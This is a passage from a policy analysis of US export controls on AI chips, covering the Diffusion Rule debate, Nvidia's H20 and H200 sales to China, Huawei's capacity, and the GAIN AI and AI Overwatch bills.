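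Anthropic wanted a lower limit because it feared smugglers would exploit this one. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warns that people could make several purchases just under the limit to avoid scrutiny. But a single company could not legally have done this, because the limit covers everything that one ultimate parent company receives in a calendar year, according to *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Smugglers would have needed several companies that appeared to have different owners, or buyers willing to sign false certificates. Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipping more than about 200 H100s, but did not need its approval.

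Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries, which makes a scheme with ten buyers plausible. It is less clear how much such a scheme would have mattered, since Amodei himself thought it would take millions of chips to be decisive. Getting a million chips through the exception in one year would have taken almost 600 buyers.

A lower limit would also have affected ordinary customers. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the exception, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. If BIS had halved the limit to 850 chips, a hospital ordering 100 would still have been exempt, but a university ordering 1,000 would have had to apply for a licence and wait for a decision. The university's order would have used 2% of the country's quota, and BIS would have refused it if other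 buyers had already used up the rest. Smugglers would have needed 20 companies instead of ten to get the same number of chips, which is a small obstacle if shell companies are cheap to set up.

Anthropic (2025) had first asked for a lower limit on 6 March, in its advice to the White House on a national AI plan. It accepted that the exception served legitimate commerce. It wanted officials from the agencies that review validated end users to weigh the risk of smuggling against the cost to buyers, and did not propose a figure itself.

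### Nvidia and Oracle

In a statement, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that the administration had "drafted in secret". He argued that it would do nothing for American security, and that the United States wins by competing and by sharing its technology with the world. He also objected that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. This was misleading, because the rule let companies send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the third tier without a licence.

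Nvidia had the most sales at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned more abroad than in the United States, got 17% of its revenue from China, and held over 80% of the market for graphics processing units, the type of chip behind most AI. These figures don't show how much Nvidia sold in the middle tier, but limits on AI chips in some 143 countries would mostly have applied to its products. The immediate loss might have been small, since chips were scarce and American buyers could have bought many of the chips that the quotas kept out of other countries. The quotas would have cost Nvidia more once supply caught up with demand.

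Oracle rents out computing power around the world, and its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, attacked the plan three times. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) predicted that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025) responded to a leaked draft, saying it would shrink the chip market for American firms by 80%. Glueck thought the draft's exception for small orders was too small to be useful, but Anthropic later found the final rule's version too generous.

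Glueck's February post on the final rule focused on the percentage limits. If a cloud company put the full 7% of its computing power in each middle-tier country it served, it would reach the 25% limit after about 3.6 countries (25 ÷ 7). He concluded that most countries would get no chips from American companies through this route. But the calculation gives the smallest number of countries that could use up the allowance. A company could have put 1% in each of 25 countries, and its competitors could have served others.

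Glueck's better argument was against using percentages at all, because a company that installed more chips in the United States, even for gaming, could then send more abroad. The danger from a cluster in Indonesia, for example, does not depend on how many chips its owner has in the United States. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most computing power at home, which was one of the White House's aims.

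Oracle also objected that cloud companies would have to meet FedRAMP High, a set of security standards for sensitive US government data, at every foreign data centre that relied on their trusted status. Glueck wrote that no foreign data centre met these standards, because they require American jurisdiction. He accepted controls on the largest clusters, which in his view draw too much power to hide, and on uses such as weapons design. He wanted the government to withdraw the rule and start again after consulting the industry.

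### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February 2025, asked the government to remove the quantity limits and stop putting friendly countries in the middle tier. Unlike Oracle, Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and the restrictions on how customers could use AI. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to approve applications and enforce the rule.

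Microsoft named nine countries, including Poland, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia, where it and other American companies had significant data centre operations. It had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. It wrote that customers in the middle tier now worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing power in future, and that they would look to China instead. Microsoft called this a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared it to the rapid spread of Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier.

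Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres that year, more than half of it in the United States, so the requirement to keep half of its computing power at home would probably not have been a problem. The limits on middle-tier countries might have been. Keeping the rule's security standards could even have helped Microsoft against smaller cloud companies, which would have had to spread the cost of compliance over fewer data centres.

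OpenAI asked for a bigger change to the tiers. On 13 March, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, advised the White House to open the first tier to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and had a low risk of diverting chips. The middle tier would contain only countries with a history of letting restricted chips or other American technology reach China and its allies. This would have reversed the rule's default, under which a country faced quotas unless it was one of the 18 chosen allies.

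OpenAI also wanted to end country quotas in the enlarged first tier and to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips. The two measures together would have increased the supply of American chips while closing off the main Chinese alternative. OpenAI described its plan as applying a "commercial growth lens", and said that ChatGPT had more than 400 million users. The rule put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so OpenAI could have kept serving customers in middle-tier countries from data centres elsewhere, but the quotas would have limited how much computing power it could use there.

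### Anthropic

Anthropic, which also sold access to its models over the internet, took the opposite view. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, "strongly supports" the rule. Besides a lower limit on small orders, it asked for two changes:

- Middle-tier countries with secure data centres should be able to get more chips, or move up a tier, by signing agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling and align their export controls.
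- BIS should get more money and staff for enforcement.

Anthropic also urged the government to keep the rule in force while considering any changes, because Chinese firms were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

Anthropic combined the denial argument with a fear that AI data centres would move abroad. Foreign governments were offering cheap energy and large investments, and Anthropic thought the United States could depend on data centres in other countries within three to five years. It pointed out that America's share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. Chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build everywhere at once, so quotas abroad would mean more construction at home. The quotas could also have left more computing power in the United States for Anthropic to rent.

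Microsoft argued that growth at home partly depended on sales abroad, which help pay for investment and create orders for American suppliers, such as a generator factory in Indiana that supplies Poland. The disagreement is partly about timing. While chips are scarce, each chip sent to Warsaw is one fewer for an American data centre, but over several years foreign customers can pay for more chip production and more data centres in both countries.

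Anthropic cited an analysis by Epoch AI as evidence that existing controls worked. According to the analysis, American developers had increased the computing power they used for training about fivefold a year since late 2021, compared with threefold for Chinese developers. If those rates held, the gap would grow more than fourfold in three years. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the first chip controls, in October 2022, so something else may have started it.

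### The Senate hearing and the withdrawal

On 8 May 2025, a week before the rule's compliance deadline, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned four executives about competition with China: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. No one from Anthropic testified.

All four witnesses urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach to AI, according to *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Much of the hearing was about energy, jobs and infrastructure. When Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked how the government could help American technology spread around the world, Smith called for effective export controls and reforms to the Diffusion Rule, according to a memo by Tiber Creek Group (2025). The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, also pressed for faster adoption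 of American AI abroad (Senate Commerce Committee, *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*).

Five days later, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Freshfields' *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule was overly bureaucratic, damaged diplomatic relations and stifled innovation. Nvidia and Oracle had made the same complaints about bureaucracy and innovation, and Microsoft had raised the effect on allies such as Poland.

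The decision went further than Microsoft or OpenAI had asked, because it also dropped the security standards and the tiers. BIS said it would issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, a copy of the export regulations saved in August 2026, still lists the rule's small-order exception.

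In July 2025, the administration turned to promoting exports. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes a new programme to help companies sell packages of American chips, models and other AI technology abroad, with support that could include loans and guarantees. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw the rule's withdrawal and new deals with Gulf states as early signs of this change.

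### Would buyers have turned to China?

Nvidia's allies in this dispute predicted that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. Nobody can test the prediction directly because the rule was withdrawn. Microsoft reported that its customers were worried, but neither its post nor Glueck's February post named a buyer that had switched to Chinese chips.

Chinese companies would have struggled to meet much of the demand while the quotas were due to apply. In its comment, Anthropic said that Huawei's newest chip had half the computing power per watt of Nvidia's best, and that only about 20% of the units of an earlier Huawei chip were made without defects. Glueck argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but Huawei would then have had to produce more. If four countries had each wanted 50,000 more H100 equivalents than their quotas allowed, their combined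 extra demand would have equaled about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

Huawei's gains inside China after the interruption to H20 sales fit the warning better. But Chinese buyers, unlike those in Poland or Brazil, had a supplier in their own country and a government that was promoting domestic chips.

Chinese models were a more realistic alternative than Chinese chips. Glueck warned in February 2025 that customers could use models such as DeepSeek's through Chinese cloud companies, which the rule did not limit. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that middle-tier countries would gradually move out of American control, and that the rule would push them towards open models because it controlled the weights of advanced closed ones. Anthropic later also worried about cheap Chinese models. But customers can run Chinese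 open models on American chips, so if these models spread, a chip shortage would not necessarily be the cause.

Anthropic had predicted that delaying the rule would give China time to get chips through third countries. The reported use of Southeast Asian data centres by Alibaba and ByteDance fits this prediction. No country in that region was in the first tier, so the quotas would have limited how many chips such data centres could get. The rule's security standards were also supposed to keep Chinese developers from using data centres run by validated companies. Whether these measures would have worked depends on enforcement, and both Microsoft and Anthropic thought BIS needed more resources for it.

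## Nvidia's chips for China, from the H20 to the H200

The Diffusion Rule's quotas never took effect, but Nvidia's access to China changed several times between April 2025 and November 2026. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again in return for a payment, and then approved the stronger H200. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, lobbied for both approvals. Nvidia then sold far less than it had hoped, largely because the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chips.

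### Huang's case for selling

Huang made the dependence argument at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who put the case for controls to him. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that developers tend to stay with the chips and software they know. He argued that if they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, and their money will pay for better Huawei chips instead of better American ones.

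Huang also fears losing customers outside China. He said that China contributes more open models than any other country, and a model tends to run best on the chips its developers used. If those developers move to Huawei, a company in India or Africa that adopts a Chinese model will have a reason to buy Huawei's chips. He told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Nvidia also warns investors that open models running on competitors' platforms could reduce demand for its products, in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026.

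Patel's main objection was that the same chips would make Chinese AI more dangerous. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just held back from general release because it could find serious flaws in widely used software. Because an American developer had reached that ability first, other companies had time to fix the flaws. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China already had enough chips, energy and researchers to do the same. If he is right, refusing to sell chips to China would not stop it from developing this ability.

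But Patel's objection applies whether or not China has passed some threshold. More chips let a country train a given model sooner and run more copies of it, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. When Patel asked Huang to accept this as a potential downside of selling, Huang responded by describing the harm of losing the market. He also dismissed Amodei's comparison of chip sales to nuclear weapons as "lunacy".

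Huang said that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, though Epoch AI's estimates suggest a ratio closer to 14 to 1. His statement is in tension with his claim that China has plenty of computing power, because each shipment makes more difference if China has less.

Much of the dispute is about which chips are weak enough to sell to China. Huang told Patel that "nobody's advocating all or nothing", and he thinks American developers should get Nvidia's newest chips first and in the largest numbers. The Biden administration accepted part of this reasoning. Its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" such as the H20 to China while keeping the best ones for the United States and its allies, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

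### CUDA and the cost of switching

Huang's claim that developers stay with what they know depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. A graphics processor is fast when it can do many similar calculations at once. With CUDA, a programmer writes such a calculation as a small program called a kernel, and the chip runs it on thousands of pieces of data in parallel while an ordinary processor handles the rest. Nvidia and others have written large libraries of kernels tuned to Nvidia's chips. Most AI developers never write a kernel because the standard tools for building models call those libraries.

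CUDA programs do not run directly on Huawei's chips. A developer who switches has to replace Nvidia's libraries with Huawei's, rewrite any custom kernels, and track down whatever has become slower or less reliable.

Patel doubted that this amounts to lock-in. He noted that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and said Chinese developers could learn to do the same. He added that Tesla and Apple sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without stopping Chinese rivals from catching up. Huang replied that a driver can change car brands in a day, whereas people have stayed with computing platforms such as x86, the design behind most PC processors, for decades. He said that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work and that most users want something that works out of the box.

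Both points can be true, but for different customers. A developer that spends billions on computing power can afford engineers to move its models to other chips, while a small company usually can't. CUDA therefore does the least to keep the largest Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips, and their choices matter most to Huang's argument.

It also varies with the task. Chen Jing, of a Chinese institute for technology and strategy, told Global Times that Chinese chips can already do much of inference, the running of finished models (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). Training is harder to move to them, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Chen expects CUDA to lose its advantage once developers have adapted their software to Chinese hardware. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese chips as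 ready, so his caution about training is more credible than his optimism about inference.

AMD has sought many of the same permissions as Nvidia. The Trump administration cleared it to sell the MI308 in China in July 2025, and it later applied to sell the MI325X, which is roughly comparable to the H200. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was among the Senate witnesses who wanted a hands-off approach to AI. When licensing became a scandal in November 2026, AMD's statement focused on obeying the rules and serving its customers. AMD benefits from the general case for selling, but CUDA is Nvidia's product, and a Chinese developer who learns to move models off Nvidia's chips becomes easier for AMD, as well as Huawei, to win as a customer.

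### The H20 ban and the 15% payment

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Nvidia had already built or ordered chips for Chinese customers, and it took a charge of $4.5 billion, about 3.5% of its operating profit for the financial year, for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. It later sold some of the H20s outside China and recovered $180 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

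After Huang held meetings at the White House and in Beijing, the administration told Nvidia in July that it could resume sales. The government then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from the H20 and the MI308, an arrangement Becher calls unprecedented. Nvidia says its first licences came in August.

Very few sales followed. In August 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, according to Fortune. Actual revenue was about $50 million, 1% of that. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call, the large orders never arrived because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Becher reports that China has warned its companies not to buy American chips.

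H20 revenue under the new licences was about $60 million by the end of the financial year in January 2026. At 15%, the government's share would have been $9 million.

### The H200 and the 25% tariff

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of sales going to the US government. In January 2026, BIS changed its licensing standard so that applicants who met extra security requirements would get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

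The 25% is a tariff on imports, although the chips are bound for China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia's licence requires an inspection in the United States before any chip goes to a Chinese customer. The tariff is due when the chips enter the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips are sent there first.

By 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

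An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly one million H100s at the end of 2025. If each approved chip counts as one H100, the approvals would have nearly doubled that total. The number requested is in the millions, which is the range Amodei considers decisive.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese customers. Nvidia shipped the first H200s in the quarter ending 26 July 2026, and they made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). The following quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, though it had left such sales out of its August forecast.

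| Quarter ending | American policy | Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China | Share of its total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 stopped, then cleared in July | None | 0% |
| October 2025 | H20 licensed | About $50 million | 0.1% |
| January 2026 | H20 licensed, H200 rule eased | Roughly $10 million | Under 0.1% |
| April 2026 | First H200 licence in February | No H200s | – |
| July 2026 | H200 licensed | Under $890 million | Under 1% |
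| October 2026 | H200 licensed | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |

A 25% payment on $2.4 billion would be $600 million. The actual figure could differ because the tariff applies to the chips' value at import, not to Nvidia's revenue, and because some of the products may have been other Hopper chips.

Many more H200s got as far as Hong Kong, where about 600,000 were in storage in early November, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue from licensed chips, which was less than $3.3 billion over the two quarters. Spread across the stockpile, that would be at most $5,500 per chip, far below the roughly $20,000 each reported for DeepSeek's older Hopper chips. If the sources are right about the number, most of the stockpile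 must have been unsold or appear elsewhere in Nvidia's accounts.

### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She had become interim chief executive the week before, when Huang resigned over a scandal. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

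CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) notes that the halt came despite the earlier American approval, which was still in force. Nvidia described its past shipments as "legal and authorized". Beijing's restrictions could account for the decision, since the company had little prospect of large sales, but so could political pressure. The day before the announcement, the American government had announced licence requirements for some remote access to chips in data centres abroad, and Nvidia was setting up a board committee on export controls.

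Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC, adding that the government had now curtailed remote access. His position would allow Nvidia to resume sales, which some members of Congress want to limit by law. AsiaOne reports that chips made in China have yet to match the H200. For a Chinese developer, that comparison is more relevant than the one with newer chips, which is the basis for Bessent's treating the H200 as safe enough.

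Chen expects Chinese companies' existing H20s and H200s to support current operations for another 6 to 12 months, so the companies do not seem to face an immediate crisis. They will have difficulty when they want to expand their clusters to train next-generation models.

### Washington's controls and Beijing's

In October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's market share in China had gone from 95% to zero, and blamed American policy. Fortune (2025) reported that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking that was a good idea. Nvidia's sales record only partly supports blaming American policy. That policy was plainly the obstacle between April and July 2025, but sales stayed near zero after Washington began granting licences, so something else was holding them back.

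In 2026 Beijing was again stricter than Washington. BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips by May. In July, a report in The Information, cited by AsiaOne, said that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training, and that Beijing's total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November.

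Beijing's caution could be a response to American controls. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. A government that expects this has good reason to support its own chipmakers even when Nvidia's product is better. But China's policy of building its own chip industry is older than the controls, so it would have some preference for domestic suppliers anyway. The controls probably made that policy more urgent, though sales figures can't show by how much.

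Washington also decides which chips Nvidia can offer China. Beijing discouraged purchases of the weakened H20 and rationed the ageing H200, but it might have treated Blackwell chips differently. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, compared with about 6 million for one with eight H200s.

Chinese companies want more American chips than their government allows. The price of those H200 servers had roughly tripled in a year as buyers turned to middlemen. AsiaOne also cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with American rules. The order totals over $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia delivers all the cards, that will be more than ten times its licensed Hopper sales over the previous two quarters.

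These companies also buy Chinese chips. Customers like DeepSeek, which reportedly wants both kinds, often buy from Nvidia in addition to Huawei rather than instead of it.

### What the lost sales cost Nvidia

Huang argues, in part, that sales to China pay for American research. Nvidia spent about $18.6 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026, or 8.6% of its $215.9 billion revenue. That was 44% more than the roughly $12.9 billion it spent the year before, in a year when its sales of AI chips to China collapsed. In the quarter to April 2026, research spending was $6.3 billion, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier, according to Nvidia (2026).

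More sales might still have paid for more research. Huang estimated the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year. If Nvidia had won all of it and spent the same 8.6% of that revenue on research, its research budget would have grown by a further $4.3 billion.

That calculation assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. On its November call (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion, up 62% from a year earlier. It also said that its cloud customers had sold out of capacity and that supplies of memory, manufacturing and power were all tight. While supply is short, some chips sold to China would replace sales to other customers. Older chips such as the H200 may compete less directly with Nvidia's newest products for factory space, which would make them easier to sell to China without reducing supply to American buyers.

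### Whether Huawei is short of customers or factories

Judging whether the controls helped Huawei requires looking at its output, because Nvidia's market share can fall without its rivals making more chips. For example, if Nvidia sells 95 of every 100 AI chips in China and Chinese firms sell the other 5, Nvidia's exit would raise the Chinese share from 5% to 100% even if those firms still made only 5 chips.

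Huang told Patel that Huawei had just had the best year in its history and had shipped "millions" of chips. The annual result is weak evidence because Huawei also sells phones and network equipment. The shipment figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of an H200, so two million of them would equal roughly 700,000 to 1 million H100s. That is most of the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which would leave little room for all the Nvidia chips they had bought over the years. Huang may have been counting weaker chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls him an "unreliable narrator" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

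The other available figures suggest slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, but in the projection that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output shrinks relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. Huawei could therefore lead the Chinese market while falling further behind Nvidia worldwide.

Whether selling Nvidia chips to China hurts Huawei depends on what limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei is short of customers, each Nvidia chip that China buys may take the place of a Huawei chip. If it is short of manufacturing capacity, it will sell everything it makes anyway, and Nvidia's chips will add to China's computing power. Huawei's reported rationing of its newest chips between DeepSeek and larger companies suggests that it can't meet demand. The rising price of H200s also suggests a general shortage.

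Huang thinks China has more than enough chip factories. Its best ones use an older process than TSMC's, but he said China can connect more chips and power them with abundant energy. He also argued that better factories explain only a small part of recent progress. He said that between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, the transistors improved by about 75%, while overall performance rose 50-fold because of better design and software.

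Connecting more chips can make a slow system faster, but it doesn't ease a manufacturing shortage. A customer who needs two Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia doubles the demand on Huawei's factories. Patel also doubted that China could make enough high-bandwidth memory. Better design helps more because it gets more from each chip, although Nvidia benefits from design improvements too.

Patel asked how Huang could say both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because Nvidia's chips were better and that China would do just as well without those chips. Huang replied that without a better choice, "you'll take the only choice you have". The two claims are consistent if Huawei can make enough chips, since Chinese developers could then still train their models, with some loss of convenience and speed. Otherwise, the developers would lose computing power, which is what supporters of the controls want.

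Huang's case is stronger over a longer period. Reliable demand gives Huawei and its suppliers a reason to build factories, and customers help Huawei find faults in its software. In June 2026, Huawei and a unit of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, tested a system for running AI models on a live telecom network. The system handled long inputs, a task that suits the H200's fast memory.

But Beijing can give Huawei such customers even when Nvidia is free to sell. The Information reported that officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, where switching is easier, while allowing some H200s for training. That policy gives Chinese developers Nvidia's chips for training, where they need them most, and still guarantees Huawei a market that helps it improve its own.

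## Bills on chip and equipment sales: GAIN AI, AI Overwatch and MATCH

The Trump administration changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China several times without needing a vote in Congress. Since 2025, members of Congress from both parties have proposed laws that a president could not relax alone. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip designers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would stop China from buying the best chipmaking machines it can still get.

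Sponsors have tried to pass these bills by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one for 65 years in a row (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*), so a measure inside it has a much better chance of becoming law than a bill on its own. The House and the Senate each prepare a version, and their leaders then negotiate a single text for the final votes. Lobbyists can therefore defeat a proposal without a public vote by persuading the negotiators to leave it out.

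### GAIN AI and the queue for chips

GAIN stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. The bill applied to exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Before exporting such chips, a company would have had to certify that it had met demand in the United States.

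Suppose a chip designer has 100 chips to sell. American companies have ordered 120 at $30,000 each, and a Chinese company offers $40,000 each for 20. Without the bill, a designer with an export licence would earn the most, $3.2 million, by selling 20 chips to the Chinese company and 80 to American buyers. Under the bill, all 100 would go to American buyers, and the designer would earn $3 million.

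Under the bill, the American buyers would get 20 more chips and might also pay less for the rest. Without it, they could buy every chip only by matching the Chinese offer, which would add $1 million to the cost of 100 chips if the designer charged everyone the same price. A priority rule is therefore valuable to large buyers even if they could afford to outbid China.

If the designer had 150 chips, it could fill every order with or without the bill. American buyers would gain nothing, and the designer would have extra paperwork and perhaps a delay in its Chinese sales. Extra chips are also of little use to a buyer without the electricity to run them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* instead recommends policies to expand clean energy for AI and attract engineers.

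### Nvidia against its customers

The bill divided Nvidia from two of its largest customers. Microsoft supported it publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud business told Senate staff privately that they also supported it, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Anthropic also backed the bill, while Meta and Google took no position.

Cloud companies had a second reason to support the bill. It would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, making it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to equip their data centres abroad (investingLive, 2025). Microsoft had opposed the Diffusion Rule nine months earlier because the quotas limited its foreign data centres. GAIN would have restricted Nvidia's sales to China but loosened the rules for Microsoft's own shipments, so both positions suited Microsoft's business.

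Anthropic rents computing power from such companies and competes with Chinese developers, so it could have gained from both effects. Google designs many of the chips it uses, which easily explains its silence. Meta's silence is harder to explain commercially, because it buys many chips and would also have had priority over Chinese customers.

Nvidia replied that it does not leave American customers short to serve foreign ones, so the bill would solve a problem that did not exist. It also argued that the bill would stifle competition, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. AMD sells the same kind of chips and would have faced the same duty to put American orders first.

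Nvidia's claim about shortages was only partly convincing. Its cloud customers had sold out of capacity that November, so some American buyers probably wanted more chips than they could get. But Nvidia's H20 sales to China were by then so small that diverting them all to the US would have made almost no difference, and few American buyers had reason to want that chip.

The bill would have mattered more if China had bought the H200 in large numbers. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every chip that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, they would have used memory and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American customers.

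White House officials, including the president's AI adviser David Sacks, told Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of GAIN, that the bill would have limited effect because the Commerce Department already regulates chip exports. The department did have that power, but GAIN would have prevented it from licensing a sale to China while American orders went unfilled.

On 7 December 2025, congressional leaders released a negotiated defence bill without GAIN, and Trump signed it on 18 December. A year later, at a Senate hearing, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House had backed Nvidia's campaign.

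### AI Overwatch and the Blackwell ban

Banks, an Indiana Republican, then promoted the AI Overwatch Act. GAIN would have let Nvidia sell to China once American buyers had enough chips, whereas Overwatch would block the strongest chips however many are available. It has three main parts, as Faisal describes the version that congressional leaders agreed to include in the defence bill:

- Nvidia and other designers could not sell Blackwell-class chips to China or other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
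- Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips.
- New restrictions would apply to Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres.

The ban would not change what Nvidia can sell today, because the administration does not license Blackwell sales to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, sees the benefit as preventing "future backsliding". A president could approve Blackwell sales as part of a trade deal under current rules, but the bill would require him to persuade Congress to change the law first. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) counts the bill among three measures that would strengthen export controls.

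If Trump signs the bill in late December 2026, the ban will last until at least June 2028. That would cover nearly all of the period in which Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive. An earlier version of the ban would have lasted two years. Jeffrey Ding expects AI to change the balance of power over decades, and on that timescale a difference of six months would hardly matter.

The 30-day review is probably weaker than it looks. Congress can already block arms sales within a set period, but it has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. If the chip review works the same way, opponents will need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to block a sale the president supports. The review could still deter some sales by making companies and officials defend each one in public.

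Nvidia could lose at most $75 billion in sales over 18 months, based on Huang's estimate that the Chinese market for data-centre chips is worth $50 billion a year. This assumes that Nvidia would otherwise win the whole market, that Washington would license Blackwell and that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it. Nvidia's forecast already excludes this revenue.

This may explain why Huang seems to have softened his opposition. At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks asked him how he could now support the bill after Nvidia had lobbied so hard against its predecessor. Huang also told senators that China should have access to older generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on them, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). A ban on Blackwell fits that position as long as Nvidia can still get licences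 for the H200. He was also speaking during a scandal over smuggled chips, when opposing the bill would have been politically damaging.

Trade groups had fought the 2026 bills more openly. In September, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described groups representing the major AI companies and their suppliers as "lobbying hard" against them, with Anthropic as the notable exception. The groups argued that the bills would stifle innovation and give the lead in AI to competitors.

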